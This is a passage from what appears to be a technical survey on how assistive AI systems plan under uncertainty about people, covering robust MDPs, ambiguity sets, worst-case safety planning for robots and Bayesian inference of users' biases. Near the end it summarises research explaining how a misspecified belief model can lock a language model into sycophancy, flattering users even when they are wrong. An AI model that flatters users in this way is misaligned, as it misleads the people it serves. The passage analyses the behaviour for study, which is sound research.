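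The paper identifies three obstacles. First, there are more possible ways of helping than anyone can learn about individually from data. Second, simple models of people's noisy movements are misspecified, so help based on them can be arbitrarily far from optimal. Third, the data come from people whom an earlier assistant was already helping, so the data mostly show what happens at the starting positions that assistant preferred.

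Behpour and Ziebart treat the problem as a game against an imaginary opponent. The assistant chooses starting positions to make the expected completion time short, and the opponent chooses completion times to make it long. The opponent must reproduce three averages from the data:

- the completion time y
- its square, y²
- y · log(distance / size + 1)

In the last of these, distance is measured from the cursor's starting position to the intended target, and size is the target's diameter. This statistic comes from Fitts's law, under which pointing time grows with the logarithm of distance relative to size. The ambiguity set contains every pattern of completion times that matches the three averages.

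To find the worst pattern, the method puts a price on departing from each average. For a starting position that the assistant chooses, the opponent maximises

w · y − θ₀ · y² − θ₁ · y · log(distance / size + 1) − θ₂ · y

where the θs are the prices and w compares how often the case will arise with how often it appears in the data. Setting the derivative to zero gives the worst-case time:

y = −(θ₁ · log(distance / size + 1) + θ₂) / (2θ₀) + w / (2θ₀)

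The first term is an ordinary Fitts's law estimate, and the second is a penalty for uncertainty. If new tasks resemble the old ones, w is 1 divided by the fraction of similar situations in which the earlier assistant chose that position. A position it chose 2% of the time therefore gets 25 times the penalty of one it chose 50% of the time. Rare positions get a larger penalty because the opponent can invent long times for them without changing the averages much. Adding 10 seconds to 2% of tasks raises the average time by only 0.2 seconds.

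The penalty corrects for the biased data by steering the new assistant away from positions that people have seldom tried, but this also keeps its behaviour close to the old assistant's. A position that the old assistant never used gets an infinite penalty, so the method can find better help only if the earlier help was varied.

The two-page paper gives only illustrative results. It maps the expected completion time for starting positions across the screen and finds several low points. A search that only moves downhill can stop at one that isn't the lowest, so the researchers ran several searches from different places. The paper reports no user trial and no measured time saving. It shows how to build a cautious assistant from a few statistics, but not whether that assistant would help people more than one that simply applied Fitts's law.

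### Sizing the set from data

Suppose the designer of the assistant in the running example asks ten people to try the suggestion, and eight follow it correctly. A 95% Wilson interval contains every true rate p that is within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate:

|0.8 − p| ≤ 1.96 · √(p(1 − p) / n)

where n is the number of people. Intervals calculated this way contain the true rate about 95% of the time. The suggestion is worth 15p − 5, so its worst case is at the lower end.

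| People who followed | 95% interval | Worst-case value of the suggestion | Better choice in the worst case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 of 10 | 0.49 to 0.94 | 2.4 | Fix, worth 4 |
| 20 of 25 | 0.61 to 0.91 | 4.1 | Suggest |
| 80 of 100 | 0.71 to 0.87 | 5.7 | Suggest |

The best estimate is 0.8 in every row, which makes the suggestion worth 7 points. If that estimate is right, an assistant that has seen only ten people loses 3 points each time by being cautious. It changes its choice once it has seen about 24 people.

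Kuhn and colleagues give the general guarantee behind this method. If a set has a 95% chance of containing the true distribution, there is at least a 95% chance that every action is worth at least its worst-case value in the set. Because the guarantee covers all actions at once, it still holds for the action the assistant picks after seeing the data.

The set doesn't have to contain the truth to give such a guarantee. In the last row, a set containing only the value 0.71 gives the same worst case of 5.7 as the whole interval, although the true rate is almost certainly not exactly 0.71. Russel and Petrik (2018), in *Tight Bayesian Ambiguity Sets for Robust MDPs*, use this freedom to choose the size and position of their sets. They argue that the usual sets make plans impractically cautious, and that their own sets give the same worst-case guarantee with less cautious plans.

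Shrinking an ambiguity set takes much more data when the behaviour is more complicated. If a behaviour takes d numbers to describe, and d is more than 2, halving the radius of a Wasserstein ball generally requires 2^d times as many observations, or 1,024 times as many for a movement described by ten numbers. *Structured ambiguity sets for distributionally robust optimization* (Chaouach, Oomen and Boskos, 2023) shows that the set can shrink faster if the behaviour splits into independent parts. However, parts of human behaviour are often related. People who point faster, for example, tend to be less accurate.

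An assistant that keeps learning also has to decide how to update its ambiguity set. In *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Derman, Mann and colleagues (2019) place an L1 ball around the estimated results of each action in each state. As new data arrive, they move the ball's centre, which improves the assistant's best guess. They keep the radius, which is the allowance for error, fixed because recalculating the best radius each time would be too hard.

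### What a sampling interval leaves out

The Wilson interval assumes that observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution, as do most of the guarantees that Kuhn and colleagues review. An assistant's data can violate this assumption in several ways.

The people who use the assistant may differ from those who tested it. If all 100 testers work for the company that built it, the interval describes only how the company's employees respond. The interval may also be too narrow if some of the 100 observations come from the same person. Suppose ten people each tried the suggestion ten times, and each person always responded the same way. Then 80 successes out of 100 are equivalent to eight people out of ten, and the interval widens back to 0.49 to 0.94.

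The interval also describes only the average across users. If that average is 80%, some users may still follow suggestions just 30% of the time. For them, a suggestion is worth −0.5, so the safe fix would be much better.

People's behaviour can also change as they gain experience or get tired. With 8,000 successes in 10,000 observations, the interval runs from 0.79 to 0.81. If the rate later falls to 0.55, the suggestion is worth less than the fix, but the assistant has so much old data that its interval still excludes the new rate.

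The assistant can cause such a change itself. People who read an occasional suggestion carefully may start skimming if they get twenty a day. Data on occasional suggestions can't show how people would respond to frequent ones, however large the sample. Behpour and Ziebart faced the same problem with data from an earlier assistant.

A designer has to use judgement to allow for these changes. In the example with 100 people, the lower limit is 0.71 and the break-even point is 0.6, so the assistant can still make the suggestion if new users follow it up to 11 percentage points less often than the lower limit. Judging whether a larger drop is plausible may be easier than choosing a radius for an L1 or KL ball directly.

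He, Erickson and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Assistive Robustness Via the Natural-Adversarial Frontier*, also avoid choosing a single radius. They write that the right value for human behaviour is unclear, so their method, RIGID, examines a range of values. It trains simulated people to make a robot fail, with a penalty for moving unlike the simulated person the robot was trained to help. A movement counts as natural if a neural network can't distinguish it from that person's movements. Varying the penalty shows how badly the robot can do at each level of naturalness.

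The researchers tested this on a simulated robot arm that scratches an itch whose location only the person knows. The robot succeeded almost every time with the person it was trained to help. But using RIGID, the researchers found many failures with people whose movements the network mistook, 40% to 80% of the time, for that person's.

Eight novices then used the robot in virtual reality, and one of the researchers deliberately tried to make it fail. For every behaviour they produced, RIGID had found one that was at least as natural and worse for the robot. After retraining on the failures RIGID had found, the robot's overall vulnerability score fell from 0.63 to 0.47, and it still succeeded every time with ordinary simulated behaviour.

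These tests mostly measure naturalness by similarity to one simulated person, so the method would miss a common human habit that the simulated person lacks. Data from real people would help, but it would still come from particular users working with a particular version of the robot.

The right amount of caution can also vary from moment to moment. The robot in *Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control* (2026) keeps a greater distance from people when it is less certain what they will do.

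## Planning for the worst case in the set

With an ambiguity set, a single decision is easy. The assistant finds the worst case for each action and takes the action whose worst case is best. But helping someone usually takes many decisions, and the person's reaction to one affects what the assistant can do next. A robust MDP extends the worst-case rule to such problems, where the assistant knows only that the transition probabilities lie in an ambiguity set. The person's reactions help determine those probabilities, so uncertainty about the human model makes the transitions uncertain too.

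### The robust Bellman equation

Iyengar (2005) and Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005) solved such problems with a small change to the Bellman equation:

V(s) = max over a of min over p in P(s, a) of Σ p(s′) · (r(s, a, s′) + γ · V(s′))

P(s, a) is the set of distributions over the next state that the assistant considers possible after action a in state s. The assistant picks an action, an imaginary opponent picks the worst distribution in the set, and V(s) is the total the assistant can guarantee from state s onward.

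Robust value iteration solves the equation by repetition:

1. Start with any guess for V, such as zero in every state.
2. For each state and action, use the current V to find the worst distribution in the set.
3. In each state, take the action whose worst case is best, and make its worst-case value the new V(s).
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until V hardly changes.

Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann (2020) explain in *Partial Policy Iteration for L1-Robust Markov Decision Processes* that each round multiplies the largest error in V by at most γ. Reducing the error by 90% therefore takes at most 22 rounds with γ = 0.9, but up to 230 with γ = 0.99. They also give a stopping rule. If a round changes no value by more than x, the policy it produces is within 2x / (1 − γ) of the best one.

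Step 2 takes most of the computation. For an L1 ball it is a linear program, and in the worst case a general-purpose solver needs time that grows roughly with the fourth power of the number of states. If the ball is unweighted and has radius κ, the planner can instead sort the possible next states by r + γV and move κ/2 of the probability to the worst one, taking it first from the best, then from the second best, and so on. Ho and colleagues handle a harder version, in which errors about some outcomes count more than others. They start with a ball of radius zero and track how the worst distribution changes as the ball grows, which takes little more time than sorting.

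In the earlier case, a person who misreads a suggestion stops using the assistant permanently. Suppose γ is 0.9, the nominal model gives a 90% chance of following correctly, and the ball has a radius of 0.1. Misreading is the worse outcome, so the opponent moves 0.05 of the probability to it, leaving an 85% chance of following correctly.

| Round | Worst-case value of suggesting | Value of the safe fix | New V |
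| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 7.75 | 4.00 | 7.75 |
| 2 | 13.68 | 10.98 | 13.68 |
| 7 | 27.92 | 27.73 | 27.92 |
| 8 | 29.11 | 29.13 | 29.13 |
| Limit | 38.35 | 40.00 | 40.00 |

For the first seven rounds the suggestion looks better, because V doesn't yet include much of the future help that the person would lose by leaving. From the eighth round on, the fix does. An assistant that trusted its nominal model would keep making suggestions and expect 44.7 points. Compared with that assistant, one that plans for the worst case expects 4.7 fewer points if the nominal model is right, and 7 more if the true chance is 85%.

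### One trait, many states

The robust Bellman equation lets the opponent choose separately for every state and action, an assumption called rectangularity. In a weaker form, s-rectangularity, the opponent chooses separately in each state but must fix the reactions to all actions before seeing which one the assistant takes. Ho and colleagues note that this is often less cautious, though the best policy may have to randomise.

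Both forms fit people badly, because a person's traits shape what they do in every state. Suppose someone accepts suggestions with probability p, whether the suggestions are good or bad, and the assistant knows only that p is between 0.5 and 0.9. The first suggestion is good, and accepting it is worth 10. The second contains a mistake, and rejecting it is worth 10. The expected total is

10p + 10(1 − p) = 10

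for every possible p. But a rectangular worst case uses p = 0.5 for the first suggestion and p = 0.9 for the second, which gives 5 + 1 = 6. It plans for someone who is wary of good advice and trusting of bad advice, although the set contains no such person. If a safe alternative were worth 7, the assistant would take it and lose 3 points with everyone.

Derman and colleagues compare this to a chess player who prepares for the worst in each position separately, even when some of those positions can't occur in the same game.

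Rectangularity is harmless when the same behaviour is worst in every state. In the example of the person who leaves, a low chance of following is bad every day, so the worst cases chosen separately for each day still describe one possible person. It causes problems with traits that help in some states and hurt in others, such as trust, impatience or a liking for detail.

The assumption also leaves no room for getting to know someone. Here is a simplified version of an example from Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*. Some people understand only explanations in words, others only diagrams, and each successful explanation earns a point. With γ = 0.9, an assistant that tosses a coin every time can expect 5 points from either type. One that remembers what happened knows the type after a single attempt and can expect 9.5. A robust Bellman equation misses this improvement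 because it allows the person's type to change after every attempt. (If the set also includes people who understand either format half the time at random, the guarantee drops back to 5, since with them there is nothing to learn.)

### Why planners don't just fix the trait

The obvious repair is to make the opponent choose the same person in every state. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013) proved that finding the best robust policy is then NP-hard in general, even for convex sets. No known algorithm can solve every case of an NP-hard problem in reasonable time as the cases get larger.

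Even finding the worst case for a policy that the assistant has already chosen can be NP-hard. Grand-Clément presents a proof in which a traveller moves between n towns and the assistant earns a point whenever the traveller is in the home town. The opponent sets the probabilities of taking each road. The probabilities of leaving any town must add up to 1, and so must those of arriving in it, which links the choices across all the towns. The opponent keeps the assistant's total low by delaying each return home. The lowest conceivable total is 1 / (1 − γⁿ), and the opponent can reach it only if some round trip visits every town exactly once. A method that always computed the worst case could therefore be used to tell whether such a trip exists, which is a known NP-hard problem.

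Recent papers have found the same difficulty in more settings. *Computational Hardness of Static Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) studies a setting where evaluating a policy is fast, but finding the best one is NP-hard, and methods that improve a policy in small steps can get stuck. *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (2026) shows that even finding a nearly optimal policy can be NP-hard when the transitions are rectangular but the costs are linked across states. This matters for assistance because a person's goals link the costs in different states, just as their habits link the transitions.

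Some restrictions on the set may help. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) shows that the general hardness result for evaluating a policy doesn't apply when the set limits the total error with an Lp norm, a family of measures that includes L1 distance. Such a set could describe someone who departs from the model in unknown situations, but whose total departure is limited.

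Ambiguity sets built from shared factors suit people better in principle. *Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018) builds all the transition probabilities by mixing a few such factors. For a person, these might be trust and impatience, with each situation drawing on them in known proportions. The opponent can choose each factor separately but must use the same choice in every situation. The paper proves that the best policy against such a set needs no memory. If the factors can depend on each other in any way, though, this construction can represent every possible ambiguity set, and finding the worst case is intractable again. Ho and colleagues note that even sets with separately chosen factors complicate the computation. *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) studies a hybrid that links only some of the states this way and treats the rest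 as independent.

Learning about the person may be the most promising approach for an assistant that works with them for a long time. *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* (2026) assumes that the opponent makes one choice and sticks to it, and scores policies by their long-run average reward, so mistakes made while learning hardly count. The paper shows that any learning method whose average regret shrinks towards zero can be turned into an optimal robust policy, but this doesn't help an assistant that someone uses only twice.

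In practice, most planners therefore assume rectangularity, even though it makes their plans more cautious. A designer can reduce the harm from this caution by checking whether the worst cases in different states could describe the same person.

### Predicting where a person could go

Robots that move near people face a version of this problem in which avoiding a collision matters more than the average outcome. Robust control plans for every disturbance within some limit. The simplest way to apply it to a pedestrian is to compute the full forward reachable set, which contains every place the pedestrian could reach by moving in any direction. Avoiding the whole set is safe but can leave the robot almost no room to move.

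Bansal, Bajcsy and colleagues (2019), in *A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Framework for Predicting and Analyzing Human Motion*, use the human model only to decide which actions to rule out. Their robot thinks that a pedestrian is heading for one of two goals and has a belief about which. At each moment it allows the actions

{u : P(u | position, belief) ≥ δ}

It then treats all the allowed actions as equally possible and computes everywhere they could lead. With δ = 0, this gives the full reachable set. A higher δ gives a smaller set, which may leave out what the person actually does.

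The robot's belief determines which actions count as likely, and that belief changes as the person moves. Bansal and colleagues therefore treat position and belief as one joint state. An imagined step to the left changes the pedestrian's position and makes the left-hand goal more probable, which changes the actions the robot allows next. If the robot initially gives one goal a probability of 80% and δ is high, it allows only steps towards that goal. Those imagined steps raise the probability further, so the prediction narrows. With δ = 0.1, the robot also allows steps towards the other goal, and the prediction spreads in both directions.

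An ordinary Bayesian predictor keeps the exact probabilities and multiplies them over time. Suppose walking straight ahead has a probability of 0.2 at every step. The probability of ten such steps in a row is about one in ten million, so a Bayesian predictor may disregard that path. A threshold of 0.1 allows every step, so the path stays in the prediction.

In the paper's main test, this difference determines whether the robot hits a pedestrian. The pedestrian walks straight towards a third goal, midway between the two that the robot knows about. The Bayesian predictor gives too little probability to the space between the goals, so the robot collides with the pedestrian. The new predictor lets the robot pass safely without having to avoid the full reachable set. The researchers also demonstrated the method on a small wheeled robot with a human participant.

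The prediction is guaranteed to cover every place the person can reach through actions that are at least δ-likely given their true goal, but only if the robot's belief also makes those actions at least δ-likely. The model can therefore get the probabilities wrong, as long as it still separates likely actions from unlikely ones. Walking between two known goals easily meets this condition, but turning back for a forgotten phone might not.

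The same calculation can show how long a robot should stay careful. In one example, the robot starts out 90% sure that a pedestrian moves at random, but the pedestrian is walking straight ahead. The robot takes between 3.2 and 11.2 seconds to become 90% sure of the truth, depending on how clearly the pedestrian's steps show it. Until then, its plan should allow for both possibilities.

Bansal and colleagues don't report how often either robot collided over many trials, or how much longer the cautious routes were. Their method is also hard to scale, because the time and memory it needs grow exponentially with the number of dimensions in the joint state. That state has three dimensions with two goals, and each further goal adds another.

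### Treating the person as an opponent

Christie and Losey (2025), in *Safe Interactions via Monte Carlo Linear-Quadratic Games*, give up exactness to get a plan in real time. They describe the interaction as a zero-sum game, in which the robot tries to keep its cost low and an imaginary person tries to make it high:

min over robot plans u of max over human actions w of cost(u, w)

The robot has to commit to its plan first, and the imaginary person then responds with full knowledge of it. This person works against the robot, whereas in an assistance game the two share a reward. The opponent represents everything the robot doesn't know about a real worker's next steps, and doesn't imply that the worker wants a drone to fly into them.

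The MCLQ method works in two stages. First it replaces the real problem with a linear-quadratic game, in which movements follow linear equations and costs grow with the square of distance and effort. Known formulas give the best play for both sides of this game. Because the real problem is more complicated, the second stage improves this rough answer by random search. An inner loop tries small changes to the human's actions and keeps those that raise the cost. An outer loop tries changes to the robot's actions and keeps those that lower it. Both loops occasionally accept a change for the worse, which helps them escape plans that are only locally good.

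Without a limit, the imaginary person could do anything, and the robot would always keep its distance. MCLQ therefore takes a nominal prediction of the person's path and considers only paths that satisfy

‖considered path − predicted path‖² ≤ λ

The designer chooses the safety margin λ. At zero the robot trusts its prediction completely.

Christie and Losey compared MCLQ with two methods that rely on linear-quadratic approximations alone. In a simple simulation that really was linear-quadratic, all three methods performed similarly. MCLQ did better in a driving task and with two robot arms that shared a workspace, and it also took the least computing time. Solving the driving game exactly took more than an hour.

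They also tested it with the wrong human model. The simulated people ignored the robot, avoided it or followed it, and the robot assumed they would do one of these, sometimes wrongly. Collisions were generally rarest when the assumption was correct. A robot that assumed people would follow it kept further away from them, but was worse at reaching its goal. The choice of nominal model therefore still mattered, even with the safety margin.

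### Gaps in the human model

Sometimes a human model doesn't determine what a person will do, which is a different problem from being wrong. Junges, Jansen and colleagues (2016), in *Probabilistic Model Checking for Complex Cognitive Tasks*, found this in a model of people walking along a pavement while avoiding obstacles and picking up litter. The model assigns values to turning left, turning right and going straight, and a Boltzmann-type formula converts these values into probabilities. The values depend only on the nearest obstacle, the nearest piece of litter and the nearest point on the route. On a grid, two obstacles are often equally near, and the model doesn't specify which one to use.

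Junges and colleagues left the tie open instead of breaking it with an arbitrary rule. They used probabilistic model checking, a family of methods that compute the exact probability of an event in a model. For a person walking alone, they computed the lowest and highest probability of reaching the far side over all ways of settling the ties. The two differed substantially unless the simulated people behaved very erratically. Adding a robot turns the problem into a two-player game, in which the robot chooses its moves and an opponent settles the ties in the worst way.

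The main drawback of planning for the worst case here was computing time. On an 8-by-8 grid, the game had 16 million states and took 20 hours to build and another three to analyse. An 11-by-11 grid took 198 hours to build. When the researchers resolved ties in the robot's favour instead, they could use faster software that built the larger model in 19 seconds, though analysing it still took about four hours. This shortcut assumes the best case instead of the worst, so the guarantee no longer holds.

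The approach protects the robot only where the researchers left the model open, and it assumes the rest of the model is correct. Some of those assumptions were visibly wrong. For example, the simulated people tended to walk in wavy lines because the model included no reason for them to take a direct route.

### Worst distributions instead of worst actions

A planner that considers a set of possible actions ignores how often people take them, which can make it far too cautious for everyday help. In the running example, people misread the suggestion 20% of the time. With a threshold of δ = 0.1, misreading counts as possible, so the worst case for the suggestion is −5 and the assistant never makes it. With δ = 0.25, misreading is ruled out and the worst case rises to 10. Neither figure is a sensible estimate of the suggestion's value.

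Distributionally robust control keeps the frequencies but allows for errors in them. It applies the worst-case rule for ambiguity sets to whole plans instead of single actions. If the set is an L1 ball of radius r and people can only follow or misread the suggestion, the set's worst case is 7 − 7.5r, which falls gradually as the designer's doubt grows. A robust MDP with an L1 ball for each state and action applies the same idea at every step.

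The better approach depends on the harm. If a misread suggestion wastes a few minutes, it is reasonable to protect the average outcome over misreadings. If a single mistake can injure someone, a designer may prefer to rule out every path to such an injury, however rare. A distributional guarantee still allows an occasional disaster as long as the average is good enough, unless the disaster counts very heavily in that average.

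Christie and Losey describe a distributional version of their safety margin, which limits the KL divergence between the distribution of human actions that the search considers and the one that the nominal model predicts. Their reported tests use the limit on paths, so the results don't show whether the distributional version would be less cautious at the same level of safety.

### What caution costs

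The standard complaint about worst-case planning is that it prepares for people who don't exist. This can happen even when every individual range is correct, as in the example with p between 0.5 and 0.9. How much this hurts the plan in practice depends on the size of the set and how the planner uses it.

In simulations with up to ten people crossing a robot's path, Christie and Losey varied the safety margin. Larger margins led to fewer collisions but longer paths. The shorter paths from small margins were safe as long as people moved as predicted. The trade-off is gradual, so a designer can choose a margin between none and one so large that the robot can't move.

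They then had 24 people build a Lego tower from parts scattered around a room while a small drone circled it. Each person spent five minutes with a drone that used MCLQ and five with one that used a linear-quadratic approximation. The MCLQ drone came within half a metre of people significantly less often, and people rated it as safer and more attentive. It also completed slightly more laps, though that difference wasn't statistically significant. The study shows that a better search can make a cautious robot safer without measurably slowing it down. But because both drones planned with game-based safety methods, it doesn't show how many laps a drone would gain by simply trusting its predictions.

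Updating the set from data can also reduce caution. Derman and colleagues report that their updated sets gave a better balance between performance and robustness. A version built on a neural network adapted significantly faster to changes in its environment than robust methods with fixed sets. These results concern changing environments in general. People would be a harder test because they also react to the assistant.

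A planner can avoid some of this loss with almost no sacrifice. Abate, Badings and colleagues (2025), in *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes*, point out that several policies can have the same worst case but perform very differently in other cases. Suppose people follow the suggestion in the running example between 60% and 90% of the time. The suggestion is then worth 4 in the worst case, the same as the safe fix, so a worst-case planner has no reason to prefer either. But the suggestion can be worth up to 8.5, and is never worth less than the fix.

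Their remedy is to choose, from the policies with the best worst case, one that no other policy can beat somewhere in the set without doing worse elsewhere in it. A second round of value iteration that considers only the tied actions and uses the best case is often enough to find one. They tested this on a slippery grid where each move came in two versions with the same worst case, one of which could turn out better. On a grid with 10,000 states, a standard program chose the better version in 21% of states when that version was listed second and in 85% when it was listed first. The second round raised both figures to 100% and added about a tenth to the running time.

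This helps only with exact ties. If the range for the suggestion started at 59% instead of 60%, the suggestion's worst case would be 3.85. The assistant would then make the safe fix, giving up a possible gain of up to 4.5 points to avoid losing at most 0.15. Abate and colleagues leave such near-ties to future work.

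## Learning about the person by Bayesian updating

A worst-case planner prepares for the least convenient person in its ambiguity set, however unlikely that person is. A Bayesian assistant starts with a probability for each kind of person it might be helping, called a prior, and chooses what is best on average under its current beliefs. It updates these beliefs as in inverse reinforcement learning, but for the person's biases b as well as their goals θ:

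P(θ, b | a) ∝ P(a | θ, b) · P(θ, b)

Suppose the assistant in the running example thinks the person is equally likely to follow suggestions correctly 80% or 20% of the time. The average is 50%, which makes a suggestion worth 2.5 points, less than the 4 from the safe fix. An assistant that considers only the next step therefore makes the safe fix, learns nothing from it, and faces the same choice the next day. With γ = 0.9, this earns 40 points in total.

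A single suggestion would tell the assistant a lot. If the person follows it, the probability that they are the 80% type rises to 0.8, and further suggestions are worth 5.2 each. If they misread it, the assistant can go back to making fixes. This plan earns

2.5 + 0.9 × (0.5 × 52 + 0.5 × 40) = 43.9

The assistant gives up 1.5 points on the first day and expects to gain 5.4 later. A Bayes-adaptive planner finds such plans by treating the assistant's beliefs as part of the state, so an action can be worth taking for what the assistant learns from it.

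### Inferring biases while helping

There are too many possible future beliefs to examine them all, so De Peuter and Kaski search a sample of possible futures. For each one, the planner draws a person with particular goals and biases from the assistant's current belief, then simulates the interaction with them. Advice that different people would react to differently leads to better decisions later in the search, so the planner rates it higher.

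In one of their experiments, a simulated manager decides how much of three products to make. The manager plans for a single estimate of demand, which is too high if they are optimistic and too low if they are pessimistic. The assistant knows neither this bias nor how the manager weighs profits, storage costs and lost customers. The average results over 50 steps were:

| Method | Reward |
| --- | --- |
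| No assistance | 123.7 |
| Observe the manager for 10 steps, then take over | 165.6 |
| Take over, but hand back control when unsure | 163.1 |
| Advice, with the option of acting directly | 175.0 |
| Advice only | 185.5 |
| Take over, knowing the true reward function | 187.6 |

Advice alone did almost as well as using the true reward function, but it needed the manager's attention at every step. For a manager who wanted to make very few decisions, letting the assistant act on its prior worked better.

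The other experiment involved planning a day trip. About half of the simulated tourists refused to consider any sight more than 500 metres from their current route. After 11 interactions, an assistant that inferred whether a tourist had this habit did significantly better than one that assumed everybody had it or one that assumed nobody did.

De Peuter and Kaski attribute much of the advantage of advice to people's ability to ignore it when it is bad. This protection fails if a bias makes someone accept bad advice. The simulated people also followed the same decision rule that the assistant assumed, with only its parameters unknown. The results show that an assistant can work out which biases a person has, from among those it already knows about. De Peuter and Kaski acknowledge that they didn't test what happens when the assumed rule is wrong.

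*Best-Response Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Bayes-adaptive POMDPs for Centaurs* (Çelikok, Oliehoek and Kaski, 2022) studies an assistant that acts unless the person overrides it. (A POMDP is an MDP in which the decision-maker can't observe the whole state, and a "centaur" is a team of a human and an AI.) As in the earlier lane example, the simulated person overrides when they expect the gain to outweigh the effort. The person assumes that the assistant will agree with them from the next step onward. The assistant has to infer both the person's bias and how much effort overriding takes them.

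In the paper's example, someone asks a self-driving car to take them to a vegan restaurant. The shortest route passes a doughnut shop, where they would give in to temptation and later regret it. The car can avoid the shop by taking a detour that adds two steps. If overriding the car is very easy, the person rejects the detour and gets a doughnut. If overriding is very hard, the car can drive straight past the shop. If the difficulty is in between, the car first tries the direct route and the person overrides it. On later trips, the car takes the detour and the person accepts it.

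Çelikok and colleagues also used the food-and-shelter grid from Dimitrakakis and colleagues, whose assistant knew the person's false beliefs exactly. The new assistant inferred those beliefs within about 10 of 100 steps. It scored higher than both the person alone and an assistant that ignored the person's beliefs. When the researchers gave the assistant the false beliefs and the person the true ones, the assistant learned from the overrides to perform about as well as the person.

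Knowing someone's error doesn't always make it possible to help them. Suppose a rover has to collect good rocks, and its operator wrongly thinks its long-range sensor is very poor. The assistant could measure every rock from the starting point, but the operator wouldn't trust the results enough to let the rover skip any. The assistant could repeat the measurements until the operator was convinced, but this might take longer than visiting every rock.

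### Inferring whether people will comply

Natarajan, Xue and colleagues (2024) tested a Bayesian assistant with real people in *Mixed-Initiative Human-Robot Teaming under Suboptimality with Online Bayesian Adaptation*. Participants steered a simulated robot across a frozen lake with holes and slippery patches. The robot could interrupt a move or replace it with its own, with or without an explanation, and the person could then accept or oppose the intervention. The robot identified slippery squares correctly 75% of the time, while people were right 90% of the time in clear areas and 40% in fog.

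The robot used Beta distributions to model a person's willingness to comply. These work like running tallies of acceptances and refusals. If a tally starts at one of each, and the person then accepts eight interventions and refuses two, the estimated chance that they accept the next is 9/12, or 75%. The robot used these estimates to simulate how the person would react before deciding whether and how to intervene.

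The researchers recruited 28 people and analysed data from 25. Each person played two rounds with the Bayesian robot, two with a robot that followed a fixed rule for intervening, and two with a robot designed to make the team fail. Teams scored significantly higher with the Bayesian robot than with the fixed-rule robot, and 68% of participants liked the Bayesian robot best.

The comparison doesn't show how much of this improvement came from learning about compliance, because the fixed rule also differed from the Bayesian robot in looking only a short way ahead and never changing its style of intervening. Natarajan and colleagues also tested a planner without a model of the person in simulations. It did worse than the full method, but they left it out of the study with people. The participants in that study all came from one university campus, and two rounds are too few to show whether the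 estimates stay accurate as people's trust in a robot changes.

### When none of the hypotheses is true

A Bayesian assistant can only choose among the hypotheses about a person that it already considers. The statistician Robert Berk showed in 1966 that if none of the hypotheses is correct, belief settles, with enough independent observations, on the one with the smallest KL divergence from the truth, however badly that hypothesis fits.

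Suppose the assistant considers only the follow probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, as before, but the true probability is 0.55. The divergence is 0.159 from the first hypothesis and 0.297 from the second, so each observation adds an average of 0.139 to the log odds in favour of 0.8. After 100 observations the expected log odds are 13.9, or odds of about a million to one. Equivalently, each correct response multiplies the odds by four and each misreading divides them by four, so 55 correct responses and 45 misreadings give odds of 4^10 to 1.

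The assistant is now almost certain that a suggestion is worth 7 points. It is actually worth 3.25, less than the 4 points from the safe fix. The person loses 0.75 points each time, and more data only makes the assistant more certain. By chance, about 13% of samples of 100 would favour 0.2 instead. The assistant would then choose correctly by making the fix, although its reasoning would still be wrong.

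As before, the error matters only if it changes the assistant's choice. If the true probability is above 0.6, the assistant settles on 0.8 and correctly makes suggestions. If it is below 0.5, the assistant settles on 0.2 and correctly makes the fix. The assistant settles on the wrong action only when the true probability is between 0.5 and 0.6, and the loss there is at most 1.5 points.

### Evidence that the assistant creates

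Berk's result takes the observations as given, but an assistant influences what it observes. *Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) applies a framework by the economists Ignacio Esponda and Demian Pouzo in which an agent acts on its beliefs, its actions produce data, and its beliefs settle on the hypothesis closest to those data in KL divergence. A behaviour can persist if it produces data that justify continuing it.

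Their main example is sycophancy, the tendency of a language model to agree with users even when they are wrong. Suppose users approve of honest answers 80% of the time and flattering ones 60% of the time. The language model, however, assumes that a single number x describes users, who approve of flattery with probability x and of honesty with probability 1 − x. It can't represent users who usually like both. The value of x that fits best is

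x = (share of flattering answers) × 0.6 + (share of honest answers) × (1 − 0.8)

If the model has always flattered users, x is 0.6, so it concludes that they would approve of honesty only 40% of the time and continues to flatter them. If it has always been honest, x is 0.2 and it stays honest. At these rates, flattery sustains itself once it makes up more than 75% of the answers. If users approved of both kinds of answer less than half the time, whichever kind the model had been giving would seem worse than the other, so it would switch back and forth. An agent with a correct model of users would settle on honesty if they approved of it more often than flattery. With this misspecified model, honesty is the only stable outcome if users approve of honest answers more than half the time and flattering ones less than half the time.

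The mathematics is sound, but the threshold of one half comes from the assumption that the two approval rates add up to 1. A language model that estimated the two rates separately could learn, by trying both, that users prefer honesty. Xu and colleagues report that experiments with six families of language models, all released in 2024 or 2025, reproduced the predicted patterns. The results make the theory more plausible, but they don't show that the models hold this particular belief about users.

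In the paper's account of deception, an agent chooses between a safe action and a risky one, and it can believe only that the risk lies within a certain range. In the running example, the risk is that the person misreads a suggestion. The true risk is 45%, and making the fix is better than suggesting it whenever the risk is above 40%. If the assistant considers only risks between 10% and 30%, its belief settles at 30% and it keeps making suggestions whatever happens. Replacing two hypotheses with a continuous range therefore doesn't help if the range excludes the true risk.

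Xu and colleagues conclude that such behaviour depends on the agent's range of possible beliefs rather than the size of the penalty. In their formula, however, the penalty matters more than this suggests. If the penalty for a misreading were 15 points instead of 5, the break-even risk would fall from 40% to 24%. An assistant that believed the risk was 30% would then make the fix, even though its beliefs about people were as wrong as before.

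An assistant can also fall into the opposite trap. If its range includes risks on both sides of the break-even point, it may always make the fix and never find out that the person would have followed its suggestions. An assistant that considers the value of learning when it plans is less likely to do this.

### Watching how well the model fits

As in the layout example, ordinary updating does not account for how badly the preferred hypothesis fits the data. A simple check would reveal the poor fit when the true probability of following a suggestion is 0.55, because a person who follows suggestions 80% of the time has less than a one in ten million chance of following 55 or fewer out of 100.

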